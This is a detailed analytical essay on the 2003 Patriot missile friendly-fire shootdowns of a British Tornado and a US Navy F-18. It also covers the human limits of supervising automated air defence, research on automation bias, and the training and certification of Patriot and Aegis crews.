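On the night of 2 April, two Navy F-18s were flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk past Karbala, in central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to its battalion's command post, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops it protected. According to the Central Command summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy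 Jet* (2004), the matching reports made all three crews "increasingly confident".

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) relies on unnamed sources for its account of the second battery's shootdown, because Riggs, a television reporter who had travelled with the battalion, left before it happened. The sources described a highly credible missile symbol, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's own position. One more tab on the console would have shown whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. Before anyone could check, the command post ordered the launchers to ready, and two interceptors launched and killed Lieutenant Nathan White.

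The accounts disagree about what the radars detected. According to Central Command's summary, the crews mistook the F-18 itself for a missile. According to Hawley, the track was a phantom caused by interference. The remedy depends on which account is correct. If the radars were tracking the aircraft, a speed check or an IFF reply might have saved it. If the track was a phantom, its speed might have matched a missile's, and there was no aircraft there to answer an IFF query.

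The exact causes of the shootdowns may never be firmly established. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to determine them, and Riggs reported that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working.

### Which mode each battery was in

Course slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) say the shootdowns were "believed to be" in automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the incidents the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a human confirmed the engagement. FlightGlobal reported that the battery that shot down the Tornado was "operating in autonomous mode".

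FlightGlobal probably misunderstood the Ministry of Defence, which called the battery autonomous in the doctrinal sense, meaning that it was largely cut off from its headquarters. The ministry did not name the firing mode, but it wrote that the crew "launched the missile" and had a minute to decide whether to engage. In automatic mode, the system would have fired unless the crew stopped it within that minute. The battery that shot down the Tornado was therefore probably in semi-automatic mode, at least against anti-radiation missiles.

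The evidence for automatic mode is stronger in the F-18 case. Hawley states that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and Riggs's sources described an automated launch. According to the Washington Post, the command post ordered the launch of two missiles, which sounds like a deliberate decision to fire. But *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, NBC News Clone's unofficial rewrite of an NBC story, quotes the summary as stating that the command post ordered the battery "to launch status" and that two interceptors then launched, which fits Hawley's account.

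The Defense Science Board called Patriot's operating protocol in the war "largely automatic". That description is compatible with a human firing at the Tornado, because the crew pressed the button for a reason the computer had supplied. If this reading is right, requiring a person to approve the shot did not prevent the shootdown.

### Two of 11 engagements

Hawley (2007) reported in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the main combat phase, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% of engagements were friendly fire. Because the sample is small, the underlying rate is uncertain. If the engagements are treated as independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to about 52%.

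Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down about one in 20,500. That rate is useful to a pilot deciding whether to take off, but a commander deciding whether to trust a Patriot crew that is about to fire should give more weight to the 18% figure.

The two numbers are so far apart because friendly flights outnumbered the enemy missiles that Patriot engaged by more than 4,000 to one. If Patriot had mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, 41,000 flights would have produced about four false missile symbols alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the symbols would have been false. A crew that had learned to trust the symbol could not have known this from its own experience, because most crews would never have seen a mistake.

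The assessment should also include the nine missile engagements. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

### The people in the chain

The table applies the four conditions for fair blame to the people who could have changed the outcome, and to the Tornado's own crew.

| | Authority | Knowledge | Time and means | Record |
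|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew that fired at the Tornado | Could fire or hold fire | Wrong label, poor air picture, no Mode 1 codes | About a minute; could wait | Witness statements, aircraft's recorder |
| Those who set the criteria and self-defence rules | Theirs to set | Could have studied the Iraqi threat | Had time before the war | Findings public, reasoning not |
| Tornado's crew | None over the battery | Did not know their IFF had failed | None | Aircraft's recorder |
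| Crews that reported the F-18 as a missile | Could question the track | Convincing label, apparently confirmed | Seconds | Battalion's recorders not working |
| Tactical director | Gave the order to bring launchers to ready | Did not know or recall that this meant firing | Seconds before launch, few after | Battalion's recorders not working |
| Commanders who adopted standby | Could choose another safeguard | Could have found out what "ready" would do | Up to ten days | Reasons not public |

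The crew that fired at the Tornado had the authority and the means to hold fire, so whether they were to blame depends on what they should have known. The British board described them as fully trained, but their training had covered generic threats, not false alarms. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an information paper from the U.S. Army's air defence school, described general knowledge of Patriot's initialization data, and of how those data shape the air battle, as "minimal". A crew could therefore do its job as taught without knowing how little evidence there might be for a symbol on its screen.

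The tactical director was in a worse position. White's father said Navy officials had told him that the pilot radioed seeing two missiles launch, and that the missiles destroyed the aircraft in less than ten seconds. The Army board that recommended a reprimand thought the director should have called off the engagement in that time. That seems a lot to ask, because the director would have had to realize that the launch was unintended, work out that the target was wrong, and get the missiles aborted in a few seconds.

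Other people had much more time, and some of them knew about the problems. Before the invasion, Riggs's team was in the battalion's operations centre when a missile symbol appeared and an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers said they had nearly shot down an F-18. An officer was writing daily reports about false tracks, which he said went to higher command. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but the Army paper acknowledged that Patriot sites had not told each other about such anomalies. According to Hawley, crew training and procedures never covered the classification errors seen in pre-war tests. Users still believed that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

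Some evidence suggests that a crew with more time and a reason for doubt could do better. Riggs's sources said that on the same night the second F-18 also changed to a missile symbol on the screens of a battery about 100 miles further south. Its officers had orders to launch, but they waited to look more closely at the flight data and did not fire. The next day, the battery that had shot down White saw 15 missile symbols at once and lost contact with the command post. It had authority to fire, but its officers held back because they no longer trusted the system. They appear to have been right, since the sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. But a crew that ignores 15 missile symbols would probably also ignore a real missile.

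### Why standby failed

In semi-automatic mode, readying a launcher and firing it are separate steps. A director can order the launchers to ready, use the next few seconds to check the track's speed, and then decide whether to fire. In automatic mode, with the launchers on standby, the order to ready them also fired them.

A cautious officer who believes a missile may be coming will sensibly ready the launchers early to leave more time for checking. Under the standby rule, however, the earlier the director did this, the earlier the battery fired. The added human step was therefore a safeguard only if the director knew that readying the launchers could cause the battery to fire.

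According to the rewritten NBC story, Central Command found that soldiers had violated "proper procedures for obtaining launch status". The summary gave no details. The director may have skipped a sensible check, or the procedure may have been impossible to follow in the time available. Either way, the procedure was a weak safeguard if it depended on one person remembering the batteries' mode while a missile seemed to be seconds away.

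Commanders could instead have put the batteries in semi-automatic mode, which would have given them the extra check before firing that they apparently wanted. Their reasons for not doing so are not public. Presumably they wanted to keep automatic mode's speed for a real missile, but standby slowed the response somewhat anyway.

The Army later replaced the improvisation with a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley described in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Weapon Safe also prevents automatic engagements, but operators must explicitly consent to engaging a track, so an order to prepare the launchers no longer has to also serve as permission to fire.

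### What changed, and what it cost

Immediately after the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, withdrew their engagement authority and required its own approval for every shot. Commanders also barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes and told pilots to use the more reliable unencrypted IFF, according to Trench Art.

Withdrawing the authority would probably have saved the Tornado, if the isolated battery could have reached another headquarters and someone there knew where the Tornado was. It might also have saved the F-18, since someone outside the battalion would have had to agree to the engagement. But it was poorly suited to defence against ballistic missiles. In the earlier worked example, a crew had 25 seconds for any human decision. A request to another headquarters could easily use all of that time, and several missiles arriving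 together would require several requests. Hawley thought the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to engage, so it is unknown how many deaths the delay would have caused.

Other changes were meant to give decision-makers better information. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) listed satellite radios that connected battalion command posts to the higher headquarters with identification and engagement authority, and software to classify and correlate tracks better. Faster links make it quicker to ask permission, but a short missile flight can still leave too little time to do so. The Army also added oversight of the decisions leading to an engagement and began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. The RAF commander who reviewed the British inquiry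 recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

The move away from fully automatic use took years. The Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement and control, which it said would require changes to software, displays and training. It also wanted safe return corridors for aircraft and repairs to Mode 4 IFF, which had performed badly in many exercises before the war. The board was "puzzled" that this problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. In 2011 Hawley described Weapon Safe as only "a step back" from fully automated engagement.

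Every added human decision slows the response to a heavy missile attack, and the Defense Science Board accepted that Patriot's largely automatic design would be needed in such an attack. The Board also expected future wars to involve missiles and aircraft at the same time. A battery's crew would then have less time to ask for permission than in 2003 and more reason to doubt what their screens showed.

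## Human limits in supervising automated air defence

A crew that oversees a Patriot battery in automatic mode exercises supervisory control, which means monitoring an automated process and intervening when it goes wrong, instead of doing the task by hand. The engineer Thomas Sheridan developed the idea for spaceflight, where radio delays of minutes or hours keep controllers on the ground from steering a distant craft directly. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) lists the jobs that Sheridan thought such a system leaves to people: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from experience.

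An air defence crew can do much of the planning and instructing before a shift starts. During the shift, it must stay alert for hours, keep an accurate picture of what is in the air, remember where the computer tends to go wrong, and on rare occasions decide within seconds to overrule it. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air defence school, asked how to make crews vigilant at the right moment. Hawley recalls that Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

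### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching for German submarines missed more of them the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He had people watch a simulated radar display for two hours and report occasional signals. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter written with tank crews in mind.

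Psychologists still disagree about why vigilance declines during a watch. Observers may get worse at telling a signal from the background, they may demand more evidence before reporting one, or they may stop looking for a while. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, notes that urging Mackworth's subjects to concentrate had no effect. A half-hour break, feedback on their performance or a telephone call reduced or removed the decline.

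These experiments apply only partly to air defence. Patriot marks a supposed missile on the screen, so the crew has to notice when the computer is wrong, with no alarm to alert them, rather than spot a faint blip.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people monitor an automated system that sometimes failed. After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at catching failures when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. But they caught failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. People seem to miss failures because they attend to the work they must do by hand instead of the apparently reliable machine. The effect appears even with a single failure. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), more participants caught the failure in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten, except when they had only a complex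 monitoring task to do.

### Losing the picture, then the skill

Situation awareness means perceiving what is around, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. An operator who works a track by hand has to look at its speed, height and origin, and builds this awareness in the process. An operator who watches the computer do the work can skip those checks, and if the computer then errs, has to rebuild that awareness before making a decision. Hawley and colleagues report evidence that people in this position notice trouble later and take longer to act. Crew members also talk to each other less when the machine does the work, so they may coordinate badly when they need to.

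Skill decay is a slower form of the same process, in which operators who rarely do the task by hand get worse at it over months. Hawley and colleagues say the problem is significant among pilots who rely heavily on automated flight controls. They also cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who worried that automated systems were "riding on the skills" of people who had once done the work manually, and that the next generation would never have had those skills. Simulators can help, but designers cannot program them with faults that nobody has anticipated.

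Most of this evidence comes from cockpits and industrial plants, not missile batteries, but the mechanism does not depend on what the machine controls. Better automation may even make the problem worse. Hawley and colleagues note from a later experiment that the more reliable the automation is, the more its eventual failure harms performance.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias can affect operators who are alert and have the relevant information. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied it with 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds to answer and part of the aircraft obscured.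 In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then made a recommendation, and the participant could switch answers. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants switched 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. People who had done well in practice relied on the AI less. Those with no correct practice answers switched over 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

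However, these figures combine switches to right answers with switches to wrong ones. Participants also had good reason to take advice, since they averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5. The curve therefore measures how much people relied on the AI, and only indirectly how often it misled them.

In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. In only the trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for age, practice scores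 and other differences.

This is encouraging, but the comparison does not show why the cadets did better. They took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did, and some of their advantage may come from who gets into West Point rather than what it teaches. They also answered a short survey, whereas a real operator might face the same choice six hours into a night shift. Fatigue may matter a good deal. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025) reports an experiment on detecting undersea threats in which tired participants were more confident in their false alarms. Automatic cues to possible targets did not improve detection, even at times of day when participants were alert.

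Experience only partly protects people from following wrong automated advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. An earlier review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The West Point result is consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since even the cadets sometimes followed an AI they could have seen was wrong.

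### Trusting too little

Operators can also err by rejecting correct output from the machine. Lee and Moray, cited by Hawley and colleagues, found that trust recovers slowly after automation fails. If the faults are systematic, people distrust the machine until they understand the pattern and can work around it. In air defence, a distrustful operator may insist on checking every missile in a salvo and run out of time. Hawley calls this being "too closely on-the-loop".

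The West Point experiment probably overstates distrust of AI. Cadets and members of the public both failed to switch to correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but the number of trials is about what the design would produce if it included every easy round with AI advice. Many of the people recorded as failing to switch may therefore have agreed with the AI from the start.

### When most alarms are false

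How far a crew should trust an alarm depends on the amount of friendly traffic as well as the computer's accuracy. Suppose a computer correctly classifies 99% of missiles and 99% of friendly aircraft, and in one month it tracks five missiles and 5,000 friendly flights. On average, it will flag 4.95 of the missiles and mistake 50 of the friendly flights for missiles. The share of alarms that are real is therefore 4.95 / (4.95 + 50), or 9%.

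| Accuracy | Real missiles flagged | Friendly flights flagged | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.95 | 50 | 91% |
| 99.9% | 5.0 | 5 | 50% |
| 99.99% | 5.0 | 0.5 | 9% |

The traffic in the 2003 war was even more lopsided than this. A single flight can also pass several radars, each of which may misclassify it. The Defense Science Board estimated that, with about 60 batteries deployed, there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft.

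But missiles do not arrive evenly through the month. If all five come in the same hour, with ten friendly aircraft in the air, the computer will produce about 4.95 real alarms and 0.1 false ones, so 98% of the alarms will be real. Any alarm during the rest of the month will be false. A lone missile symbol on a quiet night is therefore much weaker evidence of an attack than the same symbol during a salvo that another sensor has already reported.

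A 9% chance that the target is a missile may still be enough to justify firing. Suppose the missile would kill 20 people and the aircraft carries two. If the interceptor always hits, holding fire leads to 0.09 × 20 expected deaths and firing leads to 0.91 × 2, both about 1.8. If the aircraft were an airliner carrying 150 people, firing would lead to about 137 expected deaths.

A second check can make an alarm that passes much more likely to be real. If a test of the object's speed is also 99% accurate, and its mistakes are unrelated to the computer's, an average of about 0.5 false alarms and 4.9 real ones will pass both tests each month, so an alarm that passes both is 91% likely to be real. If the same interference corrupts both tests, the second adds little.

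A crew might practise on 40 alarms, all of them real. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, would then put the chance that the next alarm is real at 41 in 42, or 98%. On a quiet night, the actual chance may be close to zero. Checking took time in the exercises and never changed the answer, so the crew reasonably learns to skip it, even though the exercises were unrepresentative of the job.

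Filling exercises with missiles does have a benefit. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who train with frequent signals detect more of them, even when signals later become rare. But crews also need practice at identifying false alarms.

Warning the crew that the computer can err does not seem to be enough to make them catch its errors. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with a computer aid that detected and diagnosed faults. They told all the students that the aid could fail, but only half of them saw it miss faults during training. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had seen failures. At the second miss, the two groups did about equally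 well, so experiencing one failure had prepared the first group better than the warning had. The experiment had only 23 usable participants, but the initial gap was large.

Seeing the aid miss faults did not help the students catch a wrong diagnosis. When the aid gave one near the end, 74% of the students followed it, with little difference between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. This suggests that practice with missiles the computer fails to detect would not prepare a Patriot crew for a friendly aircraft that the computer labels as a missile.

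### Hawley's argument

Hawley draws on research like this, and on 35 years with Patriot, to argue that militaries expect too much of the people who supervise these systems. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Automated weapons cannot yet handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably, so a human must sometimes intervene.
2. To intervene well, the human needs sustained vigilance, a current picture of the situation and a deep understanding of how the system works.
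3. People are bad at sustaining vigilance and keeping that picture while a machine does the work.
4. Extensive training and experience might compensate, but the Army gives crews too little of either.
5. An inadequately trained crew therefore cannot be relied on to correct the machine, and the system is "a de facto fully automated system" even with people at the console.

Hawley goes further than the fifth step and doubts that anyone knows what adequate training for this job would be. Hawley considers reliable supervision of a complex automated system to be, in many respects, "an unreasonable performance expectation". If this is right, more training would reduce the problem without solving it.

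The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is well supported as a claim about average performance, but the size of the effect varies a lot with the task. People monitored well when they had no other task. The fourth describes the Army as Hawley saw it in 2017.

Even poorly prepared crews sometimes change the outcome. In 2003, some Patriot crews held their fire when they doubted what their screens showed. Calling a system with such a crew fully automatic in effect is therefore somewhat overstated, because that would mean the outcome would be the same with nobody at the console. But a safeguard that works only sometimes is a poor basis for assuring the public that a human is in control, or for blaming the operator when it fails.

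### Can supervision be made to work?

Designers often propose better displays to reduce over-reliance on AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which summarizes research on how people work with AI, finds that confidence scores and explanations do not reliably fix the problem and can worsen it. In an experiment reported in *Engaging with AI* (2025), however, showing users the AI's confidence led them to follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong, but some over-reliance remained.

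Asking people to decide before they see the machine's advice looks more promising, and *Human-AI Complementarity* cites evidence that it reduces over-reliance. A Patriot console could show a track's speed, height and origin and have the operator classify it before revealing the computer's label. That might work for an aircraft a few minutes away, but for a ballistic missile it would use up most of the available time. It also would not help if the radar data were false.

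According to Hawley, designers usually have to find out by trial and error whether people can supervise a system through its displays, with expert operators testing a working prototype. Hawley worries that the Pentagon tends to leave serious testing until a system is nearly finished, when changing the design is expensive.

Selective automation has better experimental support. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that people monitored automation better when the division of work between human and machine changed over time, whether a model or the operator's own performance determined the changes. Restricting automatic mode to missiles already leaves crews some manual work, and an air defence unit could go further by handing routine tracks back to them during quiet hours. It could also assign one crew member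 solely to look for the computer's mistakes, since competing tasks seem to cause much of the complacency. These measures keep the crew involved, but they require more people or more work per shift, and a crew cannot take back manual control during a large salvo.

The third reply is that good organizations can overcome the limits of individuals. The management scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe use the term *high-reliability organizations* for those that keep performing well in complex, unpredictable and dangerous settings, such as air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks. People in them stay wary, pay attention to small anomalies and catch errors before they grow. Hawley would like air defence units to work this way but judged in 2017 that Patriot units still did not. Several of the successful organizations had to build subcultures that put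 them in conflict with their parent organizations, which would be hard for an Army battalion to do.

Air traffic controllers and flight deck crews also have the advantage of handling real aircraft every day and quickly finding out when they have made a mistake. A Patriot crew may never fire in combat, so its wariness has to come from exercises and from reports of other units' false tracks. Units did not share those reports in 2003. Sharing them would take relatively few resources and would not slow down any engagement.

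Together, these measures could make supervision much more dependable against aircraft at long range, where a crew has minutes to use what it knows. They would do little against a heavy ballistic missile attack, where even Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation. A military that accepts near-autonomous operation should not rely on the crew to catch a misclassified track. Before anyone turns on automatic mode, it has to guard against misclassification by tightening the classification criteria, keeping friendly aircraft out of the area or requiring a second sensor to confirm the track.

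## Training and certification of air defence crews

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires each military service to certify that operators of its autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons are trained to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. The training must cover the weapon's capabilities, doctrine, tactics and procedures. The services must also review the training periodically so that operators and commanders understand how the weapon's autonomy works and what its limits are, including when an enemy is trying to defeat the weapon. Both duties apply to weapons that are exempt from the senior review, so they cover Patriot and Aegis.

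The directive sets no minimum hours, test or pass mark, and does not specify how often periodic reviews must happen. That may be sensible for a policy that covers weapons from ships' guns to explosive drones, but it means a service can meet the duty with either a demanding standard or a weak one. The certification requirement also covers only operators, although commanders are supposed to understand the weapon.

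### How crews qualify

Three people staff a Patriot battery's control shelter. The tactical control officer usually makes the firing decisions, the tactical control assistant readies the launchers and presses the engage switch, and a communications operator handles reports and keeps a log. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes their training in the mid-2010s. Enlisted operators took a 20-week course. New lieutenants had about six weeks of general officer training, then 12 weeks of air defence training covering several weapons. Warrant officers, the Army's technical specialists, took 35 weeks, usually after years on Patriot as sergeants, and had to score at least 80% on every exam and on a practical air battle test.

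Soldiers then work through 12 "gunnery tables" in their units, which are groups of tasks that get progressively harder. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, set out one battalion's programme:

| Stage | What soldiers must do | Deadline after joining the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Tables I–IV | Pass each individual task and fight a low-intensity simulated air battle | 90 days |
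| Tables V–VIII | Fight a medium-intensity battle with their assigned crew | 180 days |
| Tables IX–XII | Fight a high-intensity battle with their assigned crew | 270 days |

Soldiers continue refresher training and tactical seminars after Table XII for as long as they stay in the battalion. Table VIII is the entry-level standard for a crew. A battery needs at least two certified crews to count as ready, and may need three to operate around the clock.

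A battery trainer does much of the teaching on top of other duties. Graves and colleagues found that many of these trainers had little or no preparation for the role. One was a junior enlisted soldier with a "knack for teaching". An outside team from the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command does the final check before an overseas deployment and certifies the battalion's crews, which can take up to two weeks. The team runs three or four simulated battles a day, each 20 to 45 minutes long, using the rules of engagement and likely threats of the region where the unit is going. Role players act as higher headquarters, and the crews review their performance after each battle.

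The US Navy qualifies sailors for particular watch stations. On an Aegis ship, a sailor works through a Personnel Qualification Standard, which lists what the sailor must know and be able to do. Qualified shipmates sign off each item, and the commanding officer or a delegate approves the final qualification. Outside trainers also assess the ship's teams before the ship deploys. Captains have good reason to be strict when approving qualifications, because they may later depend on those sailors in combat, but they also need enough qualified people to fill every watch.

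### What a certificate can miss

Patriot certification mostly measures whether a crew follows procedures correctly and quickly, and it leaves out much of the job. These skills matter because a crew that has 25 seconds to decide and spends 20 of them finding the right switch has only five left to think.

The outside team's evaluators added surprises to their simulated battles, but Graves and colleagues saw only one or two situations a day that required a real decision, beyond deciding what to do first. When a crew did badly, trainers reran the same scenario or a close variation, so the crew could pass by remembering the right response without understanding why it was right. Hawley and Mares estimate that a scenario loses its training value after about three uses with the same people, because they start to recognize it and respond in the way they know will pass.

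Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, warn that when the job is broken into separate tasks, a trainee could meet the standard for each one and still be "clueless" about fighting an air battle. Task standards work well for setting up a launcher, because the steps come in a fixed order, but in an air battle the operator has to work out which task comes next. Cobb, Brent and colleagues (2014), in *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems*, trace this problem to the Army's practice of designing courses from a list of individual tasks, which tends to leave out decisions and coordination within the crew. They proposed that designers also study how teams work and what experts know, and the Air Defense School agreed to try this on Patriot training.

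The Army board that investigated the 2003 shootdowns criticized pre-war training for emphasizing "rote drills" over high-level judgment. It called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". People interviewed by Hawley and Mares described that standard, Table VIII, as a "learners permit".

The U.S. Army's *Train As We Fight* reports that the certification requirements did not call for practice in sustained operations, so one air defence battalion added it to its own gunnery programme. A crew that performs well in a 45-minute battle may do much worse at the end of a long shift.

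### Routine and adaptive expertise

After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army Research Laboratory produced three reports on automated air defence. They covered how automation changes the operator's job, how to design systems that operators can supervise, and how to train operators. In the third, Hawley and colleagues distinguish routine expertise, the ability to handle ordinary situations quickly and reliably, from adaptive expertise, the ability to recognize that a situation is not ordinary and work out what to do.

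For example, an operator with routine expertise sees a missile symbol, checks that the rules permit fire and prepares to engage within seconds. An operator with adaptive expertise can do the same, but may also notice that no other sensor has reported a launch, or that the symbol is on a route friendly aircraft use to return to base. That operator then checks the track's speed before continuing.

Adaptive expertise builds on routine expertise, so crews still need drills. Hawley and Mares recommend following the drills with increasingly unfamiliar scenarios, in which an expert coach immediately explains why a decision was good or bad. They call this *deliberate practice*. Crews who only replay the 2003 shootdowns may learn to spot those two errors and miss a third kind. Hawley and colleagues also want operators to know how reliable the automation is, when it tends to fail, and why, but they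 doubt that even well-prepared operators can always judge when to trust it.

The Navy reached similar conclusions from more than a decade of research after USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It found that good decisions depend mainly on understanding the situation, which takes expertise that better equipment cannot replace. It also concluded that Aegis training should develop adaptive decision-making and that crews need to train as teams. The Navy had to retrain crews again after a shootdown by USS Gettysburg in 2024.

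In 2006 Hawley and colleagues estimated that a new US officer could qualify as a Patriot tactical control officer in about eight months, and an enlisted soldier as an assistant in about nine. An Israeli Patriot officer needed at least 31 months, including time as an assistant, and a US civilian air traffic controller handling traffic between airports needed 28 to 40 months. The Israelis also gave hands-on exams after certification, and anyone who failed was automatically taken off alert duty. Air traffic controllers who moved to another centre had to repeat the apprenticeship there, although experienced ones could finish it faster.

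The psychologist Donald Norman says that entry-level expertise in a complex activity takes at least 5,000 hours of practice. A US soldier who spent the whole 20-week course and the next 270 days practising air battles for 40 hours a week would accumulate about 2,300 hours. The real figure would be much lower, because more than half of the enlisted course in 2006 covered maintenance.

Norman's figure is only a rule of thumb, and Hawley and colleagues did not show that Israeli crews made fewer mistakes or claim that either comparison gave the right length of training. Still, Israel trained its crews more than three times as long as the United States did for the same weapon. That makes the American timetable look too short, or at least puts the burden on the Army to show that it is long enough.

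### Attempts to train judgment

After 2003, the Army changed its training to teach crews to question the computer and to cover incidents like the shootdowns. But Hawley found in 2017 that training in schools and units had not become substantially longer. The published course lengths are consistent with this. The enlisted course was 19 weeks in 2006 and 20 weeks a decade later. Officers' initial Patriot training may have become shorter, going from about four months to part of a 12-week block, although the two reports may have counted it differently.

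An operational test in 2006 was an early sign that the changes had not gone far enough. The Army was testing software meant to fix many of the problems from 2003. The test unit completed its training events without reaching its performance goals, and Hawley reported that during the test, friendly-fire engagements like those in the war were still "all-too-frequent". Army evaluators concluded that the upgraded system required more of operators than the training standard provided. J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, made the same point about a Patriot test in a comment that Armed Forces Journal published in 2011.

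The Army Research Laboratory and the Air Defense School then tried deliberate practice with soldiers from an operational Patriot unit to find out what expertise-focused training would look like, how well it would work and how soldiers would receive it. Expert military operators taught prototype lessons using stand-alone training equipment. Hawley described the results as positive on all three counts but gave no scores and mentioned no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much the crews improved. Units could later acquire the equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley considered more important.

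Graves and colleagues at the Army Research Institute, which studies soldiers' behaviour and training, tested a cheaper approach. Their desktop trainer put soldiers in a fictional conflict in the southeastern United States, presented problems such as a possibly misclassified track, and gave feedback on their decisions. Participants' ratings of their own skills rose in all 11 areas after they used the trainer, but the increase was statistically significant in only six. These self-ratings are weak evidence that participants would catch a false missile track in combat. Another limitation is that the participants were warrant officers and tactical control assistants, whereas every tactical control officer Graves and colleagues had observed was a lieutenant.

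Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators and asked them to rank eight problems by how badly each could harm a mission. The interviewees ranked an incomplete understanding of how the system works as the most serious. They ranked automation bias second from last, partly because most of them thought the Army's warnings had already dealt with it. Warrant officers were more worried about automation bias than other soldiers were, though the groups were too small for a firm comparison.

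The low ranking of automation bias is not very reassuring, because the earlier spacecraft experiment suggests that soldiers who have only been warned about the computer may believe they will question it and still fail to when a convincing missile symbol appears. Drzymala and colleagues also found that training and evaluation on the system were still mainly procedural. They recommended standard measures of supervisory skill and more teaching about why the system behaves as it does. Crews may train differently in 2026, but these are sensible things for the directive's periodic reviews to check.

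### An exercise that tests judgment

To test adaptive expertise, an exercise has to include cases in which the usual drill leads to the wrong answer. Suppose a crew is on a simulated night watch, with its battery in semi-automatic mode. Two friendly jets are flying back to base, and one pilot has reported an IFF failure. The battalion has told the crew by radio, but nobody has entered the failure in the computer. After two quiet hours, a missile symbol appears on the jets' route, heading for the battery. The crew has 25 seconds to decide whether to fire.

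Evaluators could use three versions that look the same at first:

- The symbol is the jet with the broken IFF. Its speed and height, which the crew can see by opening another tab, fit an aircraft.
- The symbol is a phantom caused by interference. Its speed fits a missile, but a neighbouring battery that should be able to see it does not. If the crew fires, the interceptor's seeker may find one of the jets.
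- The missile is real, and the launch warning has arrived late. The neighbouring battery sees it too.

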